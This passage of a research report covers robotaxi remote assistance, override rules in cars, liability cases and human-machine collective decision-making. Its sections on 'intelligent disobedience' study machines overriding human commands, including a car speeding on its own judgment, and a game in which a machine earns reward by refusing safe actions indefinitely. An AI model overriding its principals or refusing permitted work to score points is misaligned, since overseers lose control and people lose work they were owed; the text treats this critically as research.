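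Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Staff may take control of a car moving at no more than 3 km/h and drive it at up to 16 km/h, which can get it out of a dangerous spot before anyone arrives. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stuck in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 3 km/h with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that two Chinese operators, Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide, use remote driving.

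### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. A request like this runs as follows:

1. The car is unsure which lane the cones close and sends a question. It may ask even when it could safely go on without an answer.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
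3. The agent looks at live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers. Depending on the question, this may mean confirming a lane closure, asking the car to use a particular lane or proposing a path.
5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors now show, and follows it, delays or refuses.
6. The car drives on, or stops if that is safer. If it cannot start again, roadside staff collect it.

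In one of Waymo's videos, the car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car also keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. When an agent answers, the advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, but Waymo gives no exact figure.

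### A wrong answer

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a car failed to catch a remote agent's mistake. An empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

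*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and the senator's objection about licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus, and the bus's arms were still out when the car left, so a slightly delayed picture should also have shown them out.

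The incident is better evidence that the car's safety check has a limit. A car can check a proposed path against a cyclist its sensors have detected. But this car requested help with the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little to check the human's answer against. Here the car's caution was correct, and the human's answer overrode it.

### Asking several people at once

Waymo's letter describes one agent per request. Sending the same question to three agents and following the majority could reduce mistakes. If each agent were wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three would be wrong only about 0.12% of the time.

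The car would need to wait only until two agents agreed, so one slow agent would not delay it. If 5% of answers take longer than 20 seconds, the second of three answers to arrive takes that long in about 0.7% of cases.

These figures are optimistic because the agents' mistakes would not be independent. A low sun behind the bus could mislead all three. The method also triples the work, which would be harmful when agents are already overloaded. It would make more sense to seek a second opinion only for answers that are dangerous if wrong. For example, a wrong "No" about a school bus could put a child at risk, while a wrong "Yes" would only make the car wait briefly.

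### Delay, view and connection

| Operator | Location of remote staff | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
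| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in that time. The office also notes that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

In remote assistance, the agent's thinking time matters much more than the network delay. At Waymo's median delay from the Philippines, a picture and the agent's answer spend a total of half a second in transit, and a cyclist at 18 km/h covers 2.5 metres in that time. If the agent takes five seconds to answer, the cyclist covers another 25 metres. The car therefore has to check the answer against the current scene however fast the network is. A delay of a fraction of a second does little harm if the car is stationary, and Motional says most of its requests come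 from cars that have stopped or are moving very slowly.

Remote staff mostly see what the car's sensors record. They cannot walk around a parked truck or speak to a firefighter at the scene as a driver could. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want to feed their "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, which would give the cars information their cameras can't provide. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not commit to this.

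If the connection fails, the car must reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the motorway, and Motional's cars stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary.

### How many people, and who they are

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines. The team that handles collisions and deals with the police works only in the United States.

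The ratio does not show how often the cars need help. If every request took half a minute, 70 agents working without pause could answer 8,400 an hour, so the true rate could be anything up to about one request for every five kilometres the fleet drives. All seven operators declined to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but without the total number of interactions, these shares do not show how much less help its cars need.

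Waymo requires its remote agents to have at least five years of clean driving records, tests them for drugs, colour vision and spatial recognition, and retrains them every six months. It is the only one of the seven with staff overseas. Its staff in the Philippines hold Philippine licences and are trained in American road rules. Markey's office considers this inadequate. An American licence test would not cover much of an agent's work, such as interpreting a 3D display, but it would establish a minimum knowledge of the rules, which an agent may need to apply in seconds.

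Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility's get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment, out of caution. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than the agents could answer them.

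According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose far above the usual level, and some cars stood waiting for an answer at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, and some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion, so some news reports and officials were mistaken in taking the figure to mean more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

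Delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. If 20 agents each need 30 seconds per answer, they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes behind 300 others. An operator can plan its staffing around the average on a normal day, when one car's need for help has little to do with another's, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars request the same help at once.

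Stalled cars can also block one another. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that are out, and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power so that they ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some human checks at junctions without working lights.

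### Stopping with nobody at the wheel

At Level 3, a driver who missed the takeover request can still move the stopped car. A driverless car has to restart by itself, perhaps with remote advice, or wait for someone to come and drive or tow it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from the San Francisco hearing that during the blackout, Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

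SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. A stopped car may pose little risk to its passengers but seriously harm people waiting for emergency help.

In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

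Remote staff can do more when there is time. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

Other stoppages are not caused by a shortage of remote agents. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026).

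### Is a car that asks for help driverless?

Companies that run Level 4 cars argue that the cars are driverless because the software performs the whole dynamic driving task and the fallback. Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote agents and can pull over without a connection. Changing Lanes compares the agents to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Koopman (2026) objects to Waymo's statement that a car "in autonomous mode" is responsible for its own driving. In his view, a car that requests remote help is not really in that mode. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, even if nobody steers the cars remotely.

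The operators are right that their cars are Level 4, because the SAE level depends on who drives and who performs the fallback, though a Level 4 car can still need people to finish its trips. Sometimes the car would have gone on without advice, but at some dark junctions in San Francisco, by Waymo's own account, its cars waited until an agent answered.

The number of requests alone would not show how much the cars depend on people, as Waymo noted when it declined to publish that number. Markey also asked what share of requests led an agent to change the car's plan, which would be much more informative. Waymo withheld that figure too, as a trade secret.

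### Rules

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Companies can follow a voluntary best practice that an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published in 2023. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's policies and practices in 2025 and confirmed that they met this best practice. Zoox has more specific federal duties because it operates under an exemption granted by NHTSA. The exemption permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

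California has gone further. It requires training for remote staff, and its utilities regulator defines a reportable stoppage as one of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A 2024 law, AB 1777, requires operators to provide, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law directly addresses the 53-minute call, but the person who answers may still be unable to move the car.

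After the blackout, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators need to control how operators use remote help (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill to impose strict limits, according to his office. After the 4 July stoppages, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

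## Who may overrule whom, and who is held responsible

In Austin, a Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer. When a driver is on board, most disagreements between human and car are settled through the steering wheel and pedals, and engineers usually design the car to let the driver's input prevail. There are exceptions, and in some crashes the driver's input made things worse.

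### What overrides what in present cars

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, limits the force a driver needs to override a lane-keeping system to 50 newtons at the rim. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about 9.5 newton metres, a firm pull. Many systems give way at much lower torque, and the Level 2 feature in the overtaking experiment switched off at 3 newton metres.

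Braking normally switches the assistance off. On Teslas and many other cars, pressing the accelerator suspends only the automatic speed control, and the lane steering stays on. Drivers need this override, for instance when the car wrongly detects a bridge as an obstacle and slows down. But pressing the accelerator can also leave the car steering itself with nobody ready to brake. The Tesla driver in the Katy crash overrode the software by pressing the accelerator.

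Drivers can cancel automatic emergency braking in a similar way. UN Regulation 152 requires that they be able to interrupt it, which can be through any positive action, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. Under the rule, such an action counts as a sign that the driver has seen the danger, but a driver may also floor the accelerator after mistaking it for the brake.

Some functions act against the driver. Anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to lock even though the driver is still pressing the pedal. Regulation 157 allows a Level 3 system to weaken or suppress driver input when it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and the safety envelopes from Stanford and Toyota apply the same principle to continuous steering. In all these cases, the computer only has to predict the car's motion over the next few seconds, not infer what the driver is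 trying to achieve.

### Should the car be able to refuse?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many countries' traffic laws, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts assistance systems that meet UN technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. Letting the driver overrule the system makes sense because drivers often know things that the sensors miss and are usually held responsible for the result. A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and ignores the accelerator could also cause a rear-end crash.

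*Human-Machine Interaction Design for Negotiation in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shan, 2021) reports interviews with 24 people for Mediator, an EU research project on passing control between drivers and automation. Most wanted to make the final decision and compared themselves to a rider with a horse or a boss with a chauffeur. In dangerous situations, they would put the car's strong preferences above their own and wanted it to be commanding. When only comfort was at stake, they preferred a friendly suggestion. Most participants were in their twenties and had little driving experience, and they responded to imagined scenes. All of them valued safety above autonomy, so the interviews leave out the drivers most likely to resist being overruled.

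Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should sometimes refuse. The model is the guide dog, which learns to ignore a command to cross when a car is coming. Mirsky describes five steps, which would work as follows for a driver who wants to overtake:

1. Global objectives: the car has standing goals, such as keeping everyone in and around it safe.
2. Local objectives: it interprets the driver's immediate command. Here, the driver wants to get past a truck.
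3. Plan recognition: it infers how the driver intends to do this, for example by pulling out now and accelerating.
4. Consistency check: it compares the plan with both sets of objectives and finds that an oncoming car makes the plan unsafe.
5. Mediation: it suggests waiting, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the driver.

The third step separates intelligent disobedience from simply rejecting a command. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely, as its handler requests, but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage and immediately propose another. This step is also the hardest for a car, because steering and pedal inputs are ambiguous evidence of what the driver intends.

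Mirsky also adapts the vehicle levels into a scale of disobedience. At Level 3 of this scale, the machine takes control from the human for a limited time, the reverse of a takeover request. At Level 4, a car might break the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. This example is much harder to defend, because the car would have to judge a medical emergency and put other road users at risk based on that judgment.

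Mirsky argues that research on machines that can disobey should begin where human and machine share the same goals, that designers should define when the machine may act alone, and that people should keep ultimate control over those thresholds. An attacker could exploit a machine's ability to disobey, so the mechanism needs its own safeguards. A refusal that seems wrong to the driver may also damage trust, even if it prevents a crash.

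### Safe but stuck

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models refusal as a game. The human proposes an action, and the machine either obeys or refuses. A refusal leaves everything as it was. The human can recognise an action that reaches the goal immediately but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless intermediate ones. The machine can distinguish all three. The human scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. The machine scores 1 each time it refuses a harmful action and −1 each time it refuses a harmless one.

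If the game lasts one step, the machine does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying the rest. Longer games can contain "safety traps", which are sets of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. In a safety trap, the machine can refuse harmful proposals forever and score a point each time, while the human stays safe but never reaches the goal.

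Hornig and Mirsky argue that the players will reach the goal whenever a safe path exists. Once a goal-reaching action is available, the human can keep proposing it, and the machine loses a point each time it refuses. The argument is weaker further from the goal. Suppose the human picks at random among four actions that look alike, three of them harmful and one a safe step forward. A machine that refuses only the harmful ones earns three points on average before the human picks the safe one. A machine that refuses all four earns an average of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 point per proposal, so it does better if the game lasts more than six proposals. Rewarding the machine only for its first refusal of each harmful action would remove this incentive to refuse the safe one.

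The model also assumes a static world and a machine that makes no mistakes, limits that Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge. On the road, either the human or the machine may be better informed, and standing still can do harm. Waymo's cars that stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic signals avoided the danger of crossing, but stopped Waymos also delayed an ambulance.

### Calling the human when two machines disagree

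If neither the human nor the automated system is always right, the car needs a way to decide when one should involve the other. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues add a second automated driver and call on the human when the two automated drivers disagree by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the system's errors but requires more of the human's attention.

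They first tested the idea on 50,000 photographs that two image-recognition networks classified. The networks' top answers differed on 23.3% of them. The main network alone got 8.0% wrong, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. Sending the disagreements to a human who is always right would cut this to 2.8%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen photographs would cut it only to 6.2%.

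Real people are not always right. The main network was wrong on about 22% of the disputed photographs, so a person who did no better on them would not lower the overall error. If the person were wrong on 10% of them, the overall error would be about 5.1%.

For driving, the main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the second was a neural network that steered from camera images. Fridman and colleagues had 420 hours of Autopilot driving from 16 cars, including 6,500 disengagements. They summed the difference between the two systems' steering angles over one second. With the best threshold, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3°, the method predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage within five seconds.

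That figure comes from a test that heavily over-represented the periods before disengagements. The six seconds around each of the 6,500 disengagements make up about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the false-alarm and miss rates are both 9.6%, the alarm would be on for about 12% of the driving time, and only one alarm in five would be genuine. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more disengagements.

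The second network also learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot, so it probably misses some of the same hazards. If both systems overlook a stopped truck, they will not disagree about it. Fridman and colleagues installed the method in a Tesla Model S, where a screen warned the driver of disagreements within 200 milliseconds. This was a demonstration and did not test whether the warnings improved drivers' responses.

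### Giving control to whoever is likely to do better

A delegation manager is a program that chooses between the human and the automation by estimating which will perform better. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes the general principle of giving each subtask to the team member who is best at it. Passarella and Conti had earlier worked with Andrew Fuchs to train such a manager by trial and error in simulation. It learned which party's perception was more likely to fail in a given situation.

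Mediator's decision logic assesses the driver, the automation and the driving context, then recommends manual, assisted or piloted driving. If the driver prefers another mode, the gear selector pushes back against the driver's hand. Shan designed voice messages for these conflicts. The car makes its request twice in a commanding tone and explains the consequences when safety is at stake, but asks only once and describes the benefit when the issue is comfort. Drivers earn rewards such as parking discounts for following recommendations, a questionable incentive if the recommendations may be wrong.

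All such managers depend on knowing how capable the driver and the automation are at that moment. Suppose the automation makes 1 dangerous mistake per 1,000 hours, an alert driver 0.5 and a drowsy driver 4, and the driver is drowsy a fifth of the time. Leaving the automation on gives a rate of 1, and leaving the driver in charge gives 1.2. A manager that always detects drowsiness achieves 0.6, but one that misses two thirds of drowsy drivers has a rate of 1, the same as leaving the automation on. These figures ignore the risk of each transfer of control.

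Scaraggi and colleagues cite a review of 370 experiments on human-AI teams in general, which found that the teams performed worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. Losses were more likely in decision-making tasks and where the AI alone was better than the human. A manager that chooses well between the two could avoid these losses, but bad choices are one cause of them.

### Whom people blame

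People tend to blame the human more when human and machine both fail. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

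In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants in the first experiment rated the second driver about 63 points higher than the main driver, and whether the second driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In a "missed intervention", the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. Humans then received 17 points more blame than machines in the first experiment and 13 more in the second. The machine, a rating that combines the car and its maker, got off more lightly when it shared control with a human:

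| Main driver | Second driver | Experiment | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | First | 68.0 |
| Machine | Human | First | 57.2 |
| Human | Machine | First | 53.5 |
| Machine | None | Second | 75.6 |
| Machine | Human | Second | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | Second | 48.5 |

In the second row, the machine behaves exactly as the main driver does in the first, but participants blamed it 11 points less because a human was supposed to be watching. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability do not explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

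In most crashes of Level 2 cars, both the system and the driver overlook something, as in the missed intervention. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers and that national regulation may have to compensate. However, their participants read short scenarios, while jurors hear days of evidence about a company's design decisions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it while his Tesla Model S was on Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

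In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot (Insurance Journal, 2026). It was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked geofencing to keep Autopilot from running on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla blamed McGee alone. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, says that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, and so had overridden the car's safety features.

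Under Florida law, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Courts must judge the product by the technical knowledge that existed when it was made. The brief argues that the three features were not customary in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused more phantom braking.

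The point about phantom braking is serious, but the brief is less convincing on the other two features. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a hands-free system that was limited to mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver. The NTSB asked carmakers that same year to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Causation is a harder question. With Autopilot unavailable, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. The accelerator override does not settle this, because the plaintiffs' case was about why he felt able to stop watching.

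Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) case page.

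The jury put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver, which fits the pattern that Awad and colleagues found. But it also awarded punitive damages of nearly five times the compensation, which shows that a jury can still punish a manufacturer severely if it believes the manufacturer behaved recklessly.

### Liability while a Level 3 system drives

Germany and Britain have written special rules for cars that drive themselves while someone sits behind the wheel.

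Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2017, the person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver but may look away from the road. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay on request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended. A driver who keeps watching a film as heavy snow begins to fall could therefore be at fault even without a takeover request.

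The car's registered keeper is liable to victims regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver is also presumed to be at fault unless they show that they used the system properly. If the automated system was driving, the cap on this liability doubles, to 10 million euros for death and injury. If the system was defective, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The car must record each change of control and each takeover request to help settle who was driving.

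Similarly, under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates anyone injured when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, including the person in the driver's seat, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" of an authorised car does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. Responsibility passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, which can be fined or lose its authorisation. The user's immunity ends if they ignore a takeover request until the time allowed has run out. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

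Both countries let victims be paid without proving that the software was defective, and leave that question to insurers and manufacturers. Under both sets of rules, a driver at Level 2 remains responsible throughout.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a standard from the ethics of autonomous weapons that researchers now apply to cars. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a version in 2018 with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the actual circumstances. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system, understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it.

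Having a hand on the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A car that stays behind a slow cyclist for kilometres rather than cross a solid line obeys the rule, but may fail to track the reasons of the cyclist and of everyone waiting behind. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, uses a similar case and proposes software that scores possible paths by how well they serve the reasons of the people affected. In a simulator experiment, Suryana found that driving data could capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. For example, a log can record that a driver failed to brake, but not whether the driver understood that braking was their job.

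The strongest objection concerns how people use the idea at Level 2. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that drivers carry the legal and moral responsibility for systems whose limits they cannot see, and cite research in which people blamed drivers who had little chance of preventing the crash. Careful drivers can also keep software defects hidden from the manufacturer by working around them. The 26 professional safety drivers in one study compensated for faulty software by steering early and taking over before trouble developed.

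The objection is a good argument against treating a driver's presence as proof of human control, but it doesn't defeat the standard itself. A BlueCruise driver who did not know that the car would ignore some stationary vehicles above 105 km/h fails the tracing condition on that point. The engineers who chose the rule satisfy it, so tracing, applied properly, leads to them. In a similar legal proposal, Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ronen Perl would treat the human as a "supervisor" whose liability depends on whether the system gave adequate alerts and information.

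Suryana's dissertation also proposes that drivers will feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is right, a smooth and comfortable Level 2 system undermines the sense of responsibility on which its safety depends. "Only" is probably too strong, since having to keep steering also keeps a driver involved. But drivers on Volvo's test track watched an obstacle approach and waited for the car to act, which supports the general point.

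## Collective decisions by humans and machines

A driver and a car that negotiate whether to change lanes are making a collective decision as a group of two. Some artificial intelligence researchers study the general case, called hybrid collective decision-making, in which several people and machines with different preferences must choose one action. They draw on machine ethics and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

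### Preferences, a rule and some limits

The research programme began with *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016), a paper by a psychologist, a philosopher and three computer scientists. It argued that humans and machines will often need to agree on common decisions, and its examples include driving, assistive technology and health care. The Future of Life Institute's grant page for *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists $275,000 for the project and names Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova as its lead.

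In the basic design, each participant has preferences over the possible outcomes, and an aggregation rule, such as majority voting, combines these into one choice. Preferences alone can produce a bad choice. For example, a driver and a passenger in a hurry could outvote a car programmed to stop at a red light. Greene and colleagues therefore add constraints.

A hard constraint rules out an option, while a soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees and outweighed by other considerations. Stopping at a red light might be a hard constraint and not crossing a solid line a soft one, so that the car could cross the line to pass a fallen branch. Greene and colleagues trace the need for such flexibility to Aristotle, who saw that a strictly applied rule sometimes gives an unacceptable result and sometimes doesn't cover the case at all.

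A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking a rule. It is useful on the road because a car can rarely be certain that a manoeuvre is safe. When setting the limit, the designer has to account for how often the car repeats a manoeuvre. If the limit on collision probability were 1 in 100,000 per overtaking manoeuvre, a car that overtook 1,000 times a year at that limit would have about a 1% chance of a collision each year.

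Designers also have to choose how to combine soft constraints. Suppose overtaking now scores 0.9 for travel time and 0.3 for safety, while overtaking after the bend scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores favours overtaking now, by 1.2 to 1.0. Judging each option by its worst score favours waiting, by 0.5 to 0.3. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) link the first method to utilitarianism, which adds up benefits and harms, and recommend the second for safety-critical uses. They link hard constraints to duty-based ethical theories.

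### Preferences that depend on the situation

People's driving preferences often depend on circumstances. Greene and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers driving slowly to driving fast on a country road. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents such preferences as a set of statements, each of which holds "all else being equal".

Suppose a driver gives four:

- On a country road, slow is better than fast.
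- On a motorway, fast is better than slow.
- When driving slowly, a short gap to the car ahead is better than a long one.
- When driving fast, a long gap is better than a short one.

To build a ranking, a program starts with the best combination and changes one feature at a time for the worse.

| Rank | Country road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow, short gap | Fast, long gap |
| 2 | Slow, long gap | Fast, short gap |
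| 3 | Fast, long gap | Slow, short gap |
| 4 | Fast, short gap | Slow, long gap |

Much larger networks can stay compact. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, but 20 statements are enough to describe the preferences if the preference about each feature depends on at most one other feature.

The motorway column also shows why preferences need constraints. Its second row, tailgating at speed, ranks above driving slowly with any gap. The driver never stated this ranking, but it follows from the statement that fast is better than slow on a motorway, which applies whatever the gap. A hard constraint on the minimum gap would rule out tailgating.

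The program can find the best option quickly if the features don't depend on each other in a circle, because it can settle the speed first and then the gap. Comparing two arbitrary options can take a very long time, which Loreggia and colleagues warn may be unacceptable in an emergency with two bad options.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies CP-nets to duties that arise only after someone breaks another duty. For example, a car should not block a junction, but if it does, it should clear the junction as soon as it can.

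### Keeping preferences close to ethical principles

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a method that uses one CP-net for a person's preferences and another for ethical priorities. The computer measures the distance between the two rankings. If the distance is below a threshold, the computer follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it goes down the person's ranking until it finds an option that is acceptably close to the ethical one.

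A simple measure of the distance between two rankings is the share of pairs they put in opposite order. Suppose a driver's ranking, from first to last, is to overtake now, overtake after the bend, or stay behind, while the ethical ranking is to overtake after the bend, stay behind, or overtake now. The rankings differ on two of the three pairs, so the distance is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the driver's first choice would not go through automatically. The driver's second choice, overtaking after the bend, is also the best one ethically.

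*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports experiments in which respecting the ethical principles did not significantly reduce how well decisions matched people's preferences. Measuring the distance between CP-nets exactly can be slow, because 1,024 options form more than half a million pairs. *CPMetric* (2018) trains a neural network to estimate the distance from the CP-nets themselves.

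The method's weakness for driving is that a ranking can agree with the ethical one on most pairs of options and still put the least ethical option first. With ten options, moving the least ethical one to first place and leaving the rest in order reverses only 9 of 45 pairs, a distance of 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 would let the driver choose that option. The car should therefore apply hard constraints to individual options before it compares whole rankings.

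Greene and colleagues also asked whether ethical principles could enter the vote as the preferences of an additional "dummy" agent. A driver, a passenger and a car could then outvote that agent three to one. Slides by Rossi describe a stricter arrangement, in which the moral order has priority and preferences count only where they are consistent with it. That is safer for serious harms, while an extra vote might be adequate for minor matters such as noise in a residential street.

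### Three voters can go in a circle

Suppose a car is approaching a junction where it can take the motorway (A), the coast road (B) or a mountain pass (C) to its destination. The driver wants to arrive early, the passenger dislikes motorways, and the car's software ranks routes by energy use.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A | B | C |
| Passenger | B | C | A |
| Car | C | A | B |

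Route A beats route B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Whichever route the group chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, doesn't settle the choice, because every route gets three points.

If the car's data show that the pass is icy, a safety constraint removes C. A then beats B with the votes of the driver and the car.

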